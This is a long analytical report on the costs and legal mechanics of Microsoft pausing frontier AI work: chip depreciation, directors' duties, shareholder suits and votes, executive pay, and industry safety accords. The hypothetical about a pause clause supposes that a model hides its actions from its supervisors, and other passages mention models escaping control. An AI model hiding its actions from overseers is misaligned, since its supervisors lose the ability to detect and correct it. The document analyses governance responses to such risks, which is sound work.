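### What a six-month pause would cost

Whether a pause costs money every month also depends on who pauses and what they stop doing. A small example makes the difference clear.

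Suppose Microsoft buys $100 of chips, expects them to last five years, and spreads the cost evenly. The chips then lose $20 of value a year, or $10 in six months. Suppose also that it uses 10 percent of them to train its own frontier models. The 10 percent is an assumption, not a figure from Microsoft's accounts.

If Microsoft stops that training for six months and leaves the chips idle, it wastes 10 percent of $10, or $1. If it rents them to customers instead, it wastes nothing. If all AI use stops for six months, every chip is idle, and Microsoft wastes the full $10 and also loses revenue.

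An industry-wide pause in frontier training would fall between these cases. If Azure customers use another 20 percent of the chips to train frontier models, the pause would idle 30 percent in total and waste $3. Customers with take-or-pay contracts would still owe Microsoft for their share, so its loss could be smaller.

| What stops for six months | Chips left idle | Value wasted per $100 of chips |
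|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's frontier training, with the chips rented out | None | $0 |
| Microsoft's frontier training, with the chips unused | 10% (assumed) | $1 |
| All frontier training on Microsoft's chips | 30% (assumed) | $3 |
| All AI use | 100% | $10, plus lost revenue |

A shorter chip life makes every pause more expensive but doesn't change how the pauses compare. With a three-year life, for example, leaving the training chips idle would waste $1.67, and stopping all AI use would waste $16.67.

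The 10 percent assumption seems high for now. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2, its largest disclosed model, on 16,000 chips. Even at $100,000 each, including networking, those chips would have cost $1.6 billion, about 5 percent of what Microsoft spent on short-lived assets in the September quarter alone. Failed runs, smaller experiments and reinforcement learning need chips too, but probably not enough to reach 10 percent of the chips Microsoft owns. The share could rise, since Suleyman promised in June to scale up his division's computing quickly.

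Microsoft's spending since mid-2023 suggests it has roughly $150 billion of such equipment. If so, leaving the training chips idle for six months would waste about $1.5 billion, or 1 percent of its operating income for fiscal 2026. Stopping all AI use would waste up to $15 billion, and the lost revenue would make the true cost much higher.

These sums leave out the main reason Microsoft might refuse to pause, which is that its models would fall behind. It would also have to keep paying its researchers or risk losing them to rivals, and it might depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for longer, which Suleyman badly wants to avoid. The capital spending adds little to these problems. They come from competition, and Microsoft would face them even if it had rented every chip and owned no data centres.

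### Growth in AI use and growth in capability

Microsoft's spending therefore ties it much more to growth in AI use, including use of rivals' models on its cloud, than to building its own superintelligence. Hood told investors in July that demand for Azure was growing "no matter what model is chosen", and described the infrastructure as fairly fungible, meaning Microsoft can switch it from one use to another. As long as customers want more computing than Microsoft can supply, pausing its own training might even raise its revenue for a few months.

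Microsoft's spending on data centres is poor evidence for the critics' claim that it is determined to build superintelligence, because it would need most of those data centres anyway to sell Copilot and rent computers to other companies. For the same reason, if Suleyman's team found that it could not align its next model, Microsoft could afford to stop the work, and its directors couldn't reasonably use the money spent on chips to justify continuing.

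A pause that costs Microsoft nothing may also do little for safety, because OpenAI or Anthropic could rent the spare chips to train their own frontier models. Customers also want chips for running existing models, so Microsoft could avoid this by renting them only for that purpose. A promise to stop its own training would therefore mean more if Microsoft also said how it would use the chips.

Limits on deployed systems are harder to reconcile with the spending. Microsoft increasingly charges customers for how much work its agents do, in addition to a fixed price per employee. Nadella said on the October call that the number of Copilot customers paying this way had grown by more than 75 percent in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Credit use by GitHub's agents more than doubled. An agent that waits overnight for someone to approve its next step uses less computing and earns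 Microsoft less money, at least in the short term. Microsoft therefore has a financial reason to let agents work longer without interruption, although customers who distrust an agent may not use it at all.

Microsoft's investments in other laboratories are an important exception to the distinction between use and capability. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic partly for what their future models might do. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. If an industry-wide pause reduced that by a third, Microsoft would lose $45 billion on paper, three times what it would waste by leaving all its chips idle for six months in the example above. Microsoft therefore has a large interest in the progress of frontier AI even if its own superintelligence team never succeeds.

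### How easily Microsoft could change course

Microsoft's executives say they could slow down if demand weakened. In July, an analyst asked Hood how the company would protect itself if the industry had built too much. She answered that chips are the largest part of the cost and have fairly short lead times, so "you just slow down" purchases. Microsoft can also delay construction, or finish a building and wait to install the expensive equipment. Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, when overbuilding of American railways contributed to a financial panic.

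Microsoft paused new data-centre leasing for most of 2025, according to *微软AI数据中心新租赁激增 单季超1300亿美元* (2026), a report on the filings by the Chinese financial site 中财网. The pause is good evidence that Microsoft can stop making new commitments for months, but much weaker evidence that it can get out of existing ones. Microsoft was still short of capacity when it signed its record batch of leases in 2026, so it may also have learned that holding back loses sales.

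Late deliveries in the September quarter left Microsoft's spending about $5 billion below its forecast, yet Azure grew by 48 percent, faster than the roughly 45 percent Microsoft had predicted. The company had earlier managed to get more work out of its existing chips and bring new ones into service faster. A short delay in spending evidently doesn't harm its business, though a delay of several years might.

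The flexibility Hood described exists only before Microsoft buys a chip or completes a building. After that, the company has to find another use for the asset or accept the loss. Long leases and electricity contracts are harder to adjust than chip orders. btw.media notes that Microsoft has not disclosed the locations or power arrangements for its new leases, so outsiders can't judge how many of those sites would suit ordinary cloud services if demand for AI fell.

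How easily Microsoft could slow down also depends on the reason. If customers wanted less AI, it could buy fewer chips and gradually reduce its costs. If its own staff decided that a widely used model was dangerous, customers might still want the model and have contracts for it. Microsoft could move some of them to another model, as Nadella recommends, and keep using the chips. If the danger affected every capable model, Microsoft would have no alternative to offer, and would have to either keep the systems running or give up much of the revenue it expects to use to pay for its data centres.

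## What company law and shareholder votes allow

Microsoft could afford to pause its own frontier training, and the law gives its directors more freedom to do so than the common belief that a public company must put profit first suggests. Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the corporation, but in practice it leaves them a great deal of freedom to keep a costly safety pledge or to break one.

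### Directors' duties in Washington State

In the United States, directors' duties come from the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so its directors are subject to Washington law rather than the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated.

Washington State Legislature's *General standards for directors* (2023), part of the state's corporation act, requires directors to act in good faith, with the care an ordinarily prudent person would use in a similar position, and in a way they reasonably believe to be in the corporation's best interests. They may rely on reports from competent employees, lawyers and other experts, unless they know something that makes that reliance unwarranted. A director who meets these standards is not liable for how a decision turns out.

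These lines don't mention profit, the share price or public safety. The Washington State Legislature's bill *An Act Relating to the duties of corporate directors* (2007) would have added to what directors may consider when they judge the corporation's best interests, but the law as certified in 2023 does not include the addition. Directors who pause a model should therefore have a reason connected to Microsoft's own interests. Such a reason is easy to find, because an agent that escaped control could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and provoke regulators. Nadella reportedly gave one when he warned staff that they could lose their licence to operate if they moved too fast.

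### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule gives directors further protection. *Risky Business* (Richins, 2005) explains that it generally shields directors who acted in good faith, had no personal interest in the decision, informed themselves as far as seemed reasonable and believed they were doing what was best for the corporation. Judges examine how directors reached a decision and seldom ask whether it was wise. In *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case that Richins quotes, the court wrote that directors are not liable even for a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" if the process was rational or they were trying in good faith to serve the company.

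Washington has its own version of the business judgment rule. *The Business Judgment Rule*, a guide to the state's law, quotes a 2003 state supreme court ruling, *Scott v. Trans-System*. The court protects management if its decision was within the corporation's power and management's authority, and if there is a reasonable basis to think management acted in good faith.

The law in Washington is slightly less settled than this implies. According to Richins, the state's supreme court suggested in passing in two 1990s cases that the protection also depends on ordinary prudence. A judge could then ask whether a sensible director would have made the same choice, a much more intrusive question. Richins argues that the legislature never intended this. Even if the stricter reading prevailed, a board with test results showing that a model was dangerous would have a good answer.

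The rule covers only conscious decisions, including a decision to do nothing, so it does not protect directors who failed to pay attention. A board that studies the evidence and pauses a model is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that never asks for the test results.

### Do directors have to maximise profit?

The common belief has some basis, since Richins himself describes a director's main objective as increasing profit and shareholders' gains by legal means. But that objective is not a rule that a court will enforce against each decision.

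People usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, which a Michigan court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had said he wanted to spread the benefits of his business among workers and customers, and the court made his company pay a large special dividend. But the court refused to stop Ford from spending heavily on a new factory, because judges are not business experts. A decision to delay a product is much more like Ford's decision to build the factory than his decision to withhold the dividend.

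Two Delaware cases also come up often. In *Revlon* (1986), the court held that directors who are selling control of a company must seek the best price for shareholders. This doesn't apply to a pause, because Microsoft is not being sold. *eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is more relevant. The directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, used a takeover defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to preserve the site's public-service culture. The court rejected the defence because it served a mission that was openly not meant to make the company more valuable for its shareholders.

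The reasoning in the Delaware case *eBay* could count against Microsoft's directors if they announced that a pause would hurt the company in both the short and long term and that they were imposing it only for humanity's sake. They would have to be unusually candid to say this, and they would have to ignore every commercial reason for avoiding a disaster. Washington State courts often borrow from Delaware decisions but are not bound by them.

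### A pause and a 10 percent fall

Suppose testers find that a new Microsoft model hides its actions from the people supervising it, and no safeguard fixes the problem. Under the framework's pause clause, the board stops work on the model. The next day, Microsoft's shares fall 10 percent. Microsoft (2026) valued outside investors' shares at $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, so those investors would lose about $360 billion, or roughly $48 a share.

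A shareholder can't sue just because the share price fell. If directors managed Microsoft badly, the claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder has to sue on its behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Any damages go to Microsoft.

The shareholder must also first ask the board to act, or show that asking would be pointless. *The Demand Requirement* traces this rule in Washington back to at least 1907 and links it to the principle that directors, not shareholders, manage a company. Asking is a poor tactic because, in the Delaware decisions quoted in Beresford Law's *Derivative Actions*, a shareholder who asks tacitly accepts that most of the board is independent, and the court then reviews the board's refusal under the business judgment rule.

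Showing that it would be pointless to ask is hard too. Beresford Law's *Washington Updates its Demand Futility Standard* describes how the state's courts adopted Delaware's old test, which Delaware has since replaced. A Washington appeals court adopted the new one in December 2025, in *Trimm v. Kelly*. It asks, about each director, whether that person

- gained a significant personal benefit from the decision
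- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it
- lacks independence from someone who gained or faces liability in this way

*Trimm* shows how demanding the second part is. Starbucks shareholders claimed that the company's directors had utterly failed to oversee its compliance with labour law. According to Tingstad's *Showing “Substantial Likelihood of Liability” in Washington Derivative Claims*, Starbucks' articles of incorporation shield directors from damages as far as state law permits. The shareholders therefore had to set out specific facts showing that most directors faced liability for intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. They hadn't, so the court ordered the case dismissed but left them free to try again.

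Large companies commonly have a shield of this kind. With one in place, the shareholder in the Microsoft example would need such facts about seven of the 12 directors. The suit would almost certainly fail, since pausing a model because it failed its safety tests is very far from intentional misconduct. Even if the case went further, the directors could point to the testers' reports, which the statute entitles them to rely on, and to a written policy they had followed.

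The suit would have better prospects if a director owned a large stake in a rival laboratory that gained from the pause. Miller Nash, a law firm, describes the duty of loyalty as putting the corporation and its shareholders ahead of any interest that a director has but shareholders in general do not. A stake in a rival is such an interest. Shareholders also want to avoid a catastrophe, so a director's wish to avoid one does not count. The suit would also be stronger if the directors had never looked at the test results or had used safety as a pretext.

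The same rules would also protect directors who read the test results and carried on because a competitor was about to release a similar model, so shareholders who sued them would probably lose. The framework is a company policy, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. California's transparency act could change that where it applies, because it requires a developer to follow the safety framework it has published. Directors who knowingly broke the act would risk losing the rules' protection, which does not cover knowing violations of law.

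Fiduciary duty is therefore a weak excuse for breaking a safety pledge, but it is also a weak way to enforce one.

### When a safety statement is false

Shareholders have a better case if Microsoft misleads them. Federal securities law lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement about something that matters to them. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they bought or sold shares in reliance on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

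Suppose Microsoft tells investors that a new model passed every test in its framework, when managers know that the team skipped the autonomy test. A pension fund then buys 1,000 shares at $500. Months later, the model damages customers' systems, reporters discover the missing test, and the shares fall to $450. The fund has lost $50,000, but if half the fall came from bad sales figures published the same day, its claim is worth at most $25,000. Investors who sold before the news have no such loss, and the customers would have to sue under other laws.

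An investor lawsuit over Microsoft's safety statements would depend heavily on their wording. Microsoft's statement that it screens its frontier models at least every six months describes what it does, so evidence could prove it false. Suleyman's promise that Microsoft "won't continue to develop" a system that might escape control concerns the future, so investors would have to show that he did not mean it when he said it. Courts usually treat phrases like "humanist superintelligence" as too vague for anyone to rely on. Microsoft has also called its draft Code of Conduct a "north star" rather than a guarantee, which would help its defense.

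Investors have already sued Microsoft over how it describes its AI business. *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Michigan pension fund accused the company of concealing slower growth at Azure and surging AI costs. *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) lists overly rosy claims about Copilot and the partnership with OpenAI among the allegations. A suit over safety would have the same structure but be harder to prepare, because Microsoft reports Azure's growth every quarter but may never release the results of a safety test. In a federal securities case, investors normally have to set out detailed facts before they can demand internal documents, so they would probably need help from an employee.

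Investors may be unable to sue even over a false statement. Microsoft's spokesman, for example, had to correct his denial that the Bing test in India used GPT-4. To sue over the denial, investors would have had to show that the correction lowered the share price. A drop seems very unlikely, since the test was small and had taken place two years earlier.

Because this kind of law penalises false statements but not dangerous conduct, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. State and European rules that require developers to publish or follow safety procedures limit how much a company can do this.

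### What shareholders have voted on

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals ask for a report and are advisory, so the board could ignore them even if a majority voted in favor.

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2024* scheduled the meeting for 10 December 2024. Three of the proposals called for reports on AI, covering AI-generated misinformation, how Microsoft obtains its AI training data, and the AI tools it sells for oil and gas production. The board opposed all three, and shareholders rejected them.

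The results for 2025 come from Microsoft (2025). The table also includes a proposal about data centres, which Microsoft uses for AI and other services.

| Meeting | Subject of the report that shareholders requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Political and religious bias in generative AI | 0.69% |
| December 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
| December 2025 | Improper use of outside data to train AI | 13.36% |
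| December 2025 | Whether Microsoft's checks prevent customers from using its AI and cloud to violate human rights | 26.34% |
| December 2025 | Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | 27.48% |
| December 2026 | Customer misuse of AI and cloud, as in 2025 | Vote due on 8 December |

The proposal on outside data concerned risks to public welfare as well as to Microsoft's finances, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in an investor network's database. The proposal on bias concerned how Microsoft oversees discrimination against religious or political views, according to PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*. None of the AI proposals in 2024 or 2025 addressed how Microsoft would keep control of a superintelligence, or whether it should build one.

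The proposal on customer misuse is the most relevant to containment, since it concerns whether Microsoft can detect and stop dangerous uses of its technology. The board called the requested report "unnecessary", according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza related human rights review proposal* (2025). It argued that Microsoft already had a robust programme that met international standards and had been evaluated by third parties. A month before the vote, Microsoft told shareholders in *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025) about a new channel for reporting concerns and stronger checks on sensitive contracts. The upcoming vote may have encouraged these changes, though *The Guardian*'s reporting on the Israeli military's use of Azure had already put Microsoft under pressure.

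Support of 26 percent is high for a proposal the board opposes, but far from a majority. The proposal would have passed only if holders of another 1.2 billion shares, worth around $580 billion at the end of 2025, had switched sides.

Shareholders have filed the proposal again this year with the same wording, published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the shareholders behind it hold more than $300 million in Microsoft stock, up from $80 million in 2025. That is still less than 0.01% of the company. These investors complain that Microsoft found the Israeli military's misuse only after press reports, and that the summary it published in June 2026 does not explain its method or specific findings.

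Their complaint about Microsoft's treatment of employees bears more directly on AI safety. They write that staff had been raising the same risks since 2024, and that in 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests. Microsoft said at the time that the workers had broken company policies. The investors think the dismissals look retaliatory and may deter others from reporting harm. If they are right, the dismissals cast doubt on the framework's promise to protect employees who report concerns about a model.

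Microsoft will hold this year's annual meeting online on 8 December, according to its *Annual Meeting* (2026), so there is no result as of 5 December. Later votes are less certain because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has proposed rescinding the rule that makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' rights to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). It did so in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative activist group, according to Mr. CorpGov's *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (2026). After 2027, a shareholder who wanted a vote on containment might need the board to agree to one.

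### Pressure from the share price

Directors who are safe from lawsuits may still worry about the share price. A lower price reduces executives' wealth and the value of the shares Microsoft gives its employees, and directors could eventually lose their seats over it.

A fall close to the imagined 10 percent has already happened. Stanciuc reports that a drop in January 2026 wiped $357 billion off Microsoft's market value, almost exactly a tenth of the value of outside investors' shares at the end of December. The pension fund attributes the losses to the slowdown at Azure and the cost of AI that Microsoft had allegedly hidden.

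Microsoft's capital spending was higher in both the June and September quarters than it had been in the autumn before the January fall. Executives who accept a loss of that size to build data centres could presumably accept a similar one for safety, if they thought it important enough. This weakens the argument that investors would never let Microsoft pause.

The fall also shows that many investors would like Microsoft to spend less on AI. But the same investors thought Azure was growing too slowly. They want more revenue from each dollar of spending, which gives them little reason to support those who want the company to slow down. A pause in frontier training would save only a small part of the budget and might make Microsoft's future products less competitive.

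Investors' reaction would probably depend on what they thought the pause meant. If they saw it as a short delay to fix a fault, the shares might barely move. If they concluded that Microsoft could not control its best models but its rivals could control theirs, the shares might fall by much more than 10 percent. An industry-wide pause would remove the fear of losing ground to rivals, but it would lower the value of Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

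Directors currently have little reason to fear losing their seats. In 2025, each won more than 91 percent of the votes.

### What executives are paid for

Nadella's pay for fiscal 2026 was $90.6 million, down about 6 percent from $96.4 million, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). A 5 percent fall in revenue from Xbox content and services helped lower his cash bonus. The board could make the chief executive's pay depend on safety too.

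Microsoft set a precedent in 2024, when it tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on cybersecurity after Chinese and Russian state hackers had broken into its systems. Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that year. He received about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose by 63 percent, to $79.1 million, because most of it came in shares, which had risen in value.

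The reduction was worth about 7 percent of Nadella's pay in a year when the rest of it rose sharply. If four-fifths of his latest pay were in shares, a lasting 10 percent fall in the share price would cost him about $7 million, before counting the shares he already owned. An executive who expected a pause to cause such a fall would lose more by ordering it than by missing a safety bonus about the size of that reduction.

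The board would also have to choose carefully what to reward. If it paid executives for having no models with a high risk rating, they would have a reason to pressure the testers. The board would do better to pay them for finishing every test before release and giving outside evaluators full access, because they could earn that money whatever the tests found. Shareholders show little sign of demanding such a change. Almost 92 percent of the votes in 2025 approved the executives' pay.

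### Other ways to set up an AI company

Some of Microsoft's competitors have a legal form that gives safety more explicit weight. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which have a public purpose besides profit. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. A trust has the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. When Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, one condition was that OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

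Washington has a similar form, the social purpose corporation. Its directors owe the ordinary duties but may also consider the company's social purposes, unless its articles provide otherwise (Washington State Legislature, *Duties of director*, 2023). If Microsoft converted, its directors could defend a pause without connecting it to the company's commercial interests. The practical difference would be modest, because the business judgment rule already protects nearly any pause they could explain.

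These corporate forms mostly allow directors to put safety first, but seldom let outsiders force them to. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its purpose, so outsiders whom an unsafe model might harm cannot bring such a suit.

A nonprofit's control can also be weaker in practice than in law. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to join him, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept, and Altman was chief executive again within five days.

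## Whether Microsoft's presence has raised industry safety standards

Company law leaves Microsoft's directors free to race or to hold back. The main moral case for racing is the responsible-incumbent argument, that everyone is safer if a careful company is among the leaders. It combines five claims:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not Microsoft does.
2. Microsoft is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.
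3. Being at the frontier gives Microsoft influence over those companies and over governments.
4. Microsoft uses that influence to make AI safer.
5. The gain in safety outweighs the harm done by one more competitor.

The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. For instance, if Microsoft is careful but nobody follows its example, it is mostly another competitor, and in most of the formal models of races, adding a competitor raises the risk.

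### Who has made the argument

In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google then owned DeepMind, the laboratory Suleyman had co-founded. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

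Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, reasons similarly. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, it wrote that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier". Amodei made a similar point at the White House that September, saying developers must work together to make sure they can win the AI race and "win safely", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

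Microsoft's executives have made parts of the argument, but none seems to have made all of it in one place. In his November 2025 essay, Suleyman warned that less safe developers may be able to move faster. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a national version of the case to the US Senate in May 2025, and Microsoft published his post *Winning the AI race* the same day. Smith told senators that the contest with China would depend on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", which is a reason to sell American AI widely but has little to do with safety.

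The argument's history counts against it. OpenAI was supposed to be the careful alternative to Google, and Anthropic the careful alternative to OpenAI. Suleyman now says Anthropic's approach could produce technology nobody can control. Each newcomer may have had a fair complaint about the companies before it, but none of those companies stopped competing. The same reasoning has therefore led to three leading laboratories instead of one, and Microsoft is trying to become the fourth.

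The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway also leaves out timing. If Microsoft's work brings it forward by a year, safety researchers lose a year, even if someone else would have built it eventually. Some of Microsoft's competitors have also said they wanted to slow down. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Amodei called for restraint in an essay on 12 September 2026, and that Altman and Musk quickly embraced it. They may not have meant it, or may fail to agree on terms. But if Microsoft is building superintelligence only because others won't stop, it should be among the first to accept such an offer.

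It is hard to say whether Microsoft is more careful than its rivals. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026. Microsoft has had no publicly known incident of that kind, but it has also had weaker models to test. In its best-known lapse, the Bing test in India, Microsoft violated a review process that it shared with OpenAI.

### The licence Microsoft proposed in 2023

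Microsoft called for its strictest AI rules when it had no frontier model of its own. In May 2023, Smith presented a five-point plan for governing AI on his podcast, *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*. The first step was to build on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, according to the foreword reposted by the Asian Development Bank. The plan also called for "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids.

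Microsoft's boldest proposal was for a government agency to license highly capable models. A developer would have to notify the agency before a large training run, assess the risks, and have experts inside and outside the company test the model before release. An agency with the power to refuse a licence could have limited development, whereas Microsoft's current framework leaves the company to decide whether to limit its own.

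The plan would also have suited Microsoft commercially. It included licences for the data centres that run the most powerful models, and few companies besides Microsoft could easily have met the requirements. Critics feared that licensing would shut out start-ups and open-source developers. A rule can protect both the public and the companies already in the market, so the commercial benefit doesn't prove that the proposal was insincere.

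Altman had asked a Senate committee for a licensing agency nine days earlier, so Microsoft did not start the debate. Congress never created such an agency. In Europe, however, Microsoft had lobbied officials to loosen the AI Act's burden on large developers, *Time* reported in June 2023. The company had argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that put general-purpose AI to risky uses, rather than on the companies that build it.

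By November 2024, Microsoft's emphasis had changed in America too. Nadella and Smith wrote a joint post, *AI for startups*, with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two investors who oppose much AI regulation. The four argued that laws should focus on people who misuse AI and avoid creating new barriers to starting a business, a position that conflicts with requiring a licence to develop a model.

### Voluntary promises

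The White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven companies in July 2023, according to Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023). The seven included Microsoft and Inflection, the start-up Suleyman then led. Five days later, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to advance safety research, develop technical tests and build a public library of good practice. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, said the forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby", though it could well be both a lobby and a research body.

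The commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went further. They promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that point. Microsoft's pause clause, the strongest rule in its framework, closely follows this promise. Because the British and South Korean governments hosted the summit, the clause is better evidence of governments' influence on Microsoft than of Microsoft's influence on its rivals.

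Microsoft also followed other companies on government testing. In May 2026, it agreed to let American and British government institutes examine its frontier models before release, alongside Google and xAI, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, so they weren't following Microsoft's example. Microsoft's delay is understandable because it had few models worth such scrutiny before 2026.

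Much of Microsoft's other work is less visible and probably useful. In June 2026, it signed a memorandum with Singapore to explore ways of testing frontier models (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). It also has a research alliance with 18 universities and has worked on common methods for observing what agents do, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. Microsoft contributed to an OECD-led task force on how AI companies report their safety practices. Because it runs agents for thousands of organisations, it knows a lot about logging and monitoring them, and other companies could use what it learns.

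Schools are the clearest case of Microsoft moving first. In September 2026, it reached an agreement on AI in classrooms with the American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026) reports that the agreement is legally binding and requires outside audits. Microsoft may not train AI on data from students or teachers, except in narrow cases where this could help protect students. It also may not offer features designed to make children emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

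OpenAI and Anthropic said they were discussing similar agreements with the union. Google, whose products dominate American schools, did not say whether it would offer the same protections. Josh Golin, who runs the online safety group Fairplay, called the provisions meaningful but said they would work only if every company signed. He also worried that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to adopt the product.

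### Binding rules in Europe and America

Microsoft has accepted European rules more readily than some of its competitors. In July 2025, on the same day that Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft would probably sign it, and the company later did. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Microsoft revised its framework in 2026 largely because of the code and two American state laws.

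The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the US Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike the ban from a budget bill. If it had passed, the ban would have hindered the California and New York acts that now help determine which models Microsoft screens.

Microsoft can fairly object that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow and that one federal law would work better. But senators were not offering a federal safety law in exchange, so the immediate result would have been fewer rules. Microsoft also seems to have made no endorsement comparable to Anthropic's, which backed California's act while legislators were still considering it.

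The amount a company spends on lobbying is weak evidence of its position. Microsoft spent about $10 million in 2024 lobbying the federal government on issues ranging from tax to immigration. Lobbyists must disclose which bills they worked on, but not which side they took.

Microsoft's complaints about federal policy grew louder in 2026. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Smith calling it "Regulation without transparent or complete rules". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House went over a framework for evaluating AI models with Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others but declined to publish it. The public can't tell whether Microsoft argued for stricter or weaker tests in that meeting, if it argued for either.

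### September 2026: disclosure, a standards body and a lawsuit

In his September essay, Amodei promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Suleyman responded on 14 September, the day Microsoft published its draft Code of Conduct. "Coordination means disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties," he told Herrera.

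Suleyman pointed out that the laboratories would first have to find a neutral evaluator, define its access, choose a starting date and settle the details with regulators. Anthropic made its promise without waiting to resolve these difficulties. Suleyman apparently did not promise the same access to Microsoft's models, though he could have. He also declined to say whether Microsoft would join any safety pact.

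The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal reports that he saw no need for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

On 18 September, four consumers sued four of Microsoft's rivals in San Francisco, alleging that the push to slow AI was an agreement among competitors to hold back better products. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the consumers did not sue Microsoft or Meta, and that neither company had publicly accepted the coordination proposal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had refused, citing competition and liability. Suleyman was more sympathetic, telling CNBC the same day that the industry's new caution was responsible and not self-interested, and that regulation was not a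 nasty word.

The lawsuit makes Suleyman's emphasis on disclosure look sensible. A company can show its test results to an outside evaluator without making an agreement with its competitors, whereas a pact to train more slowly is an agreement between competitors about what they will sell. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption for companies that share information about loss of control, cyberattacks or biological threats. As described, it would cover warnings between laboratories but not a joint slowdown.

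By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Microsoft was not among the companies reported to be planning it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies modelled it on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA has power because most brokers have to join and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A voluntary authority run by AI companies would lack both mandatory membership and a government supervisor, though it could still write useful tests.

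### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump hosted AI executives for lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Nadella was at the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

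The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to an independent board committee to review reports on the company's controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or deadlines.

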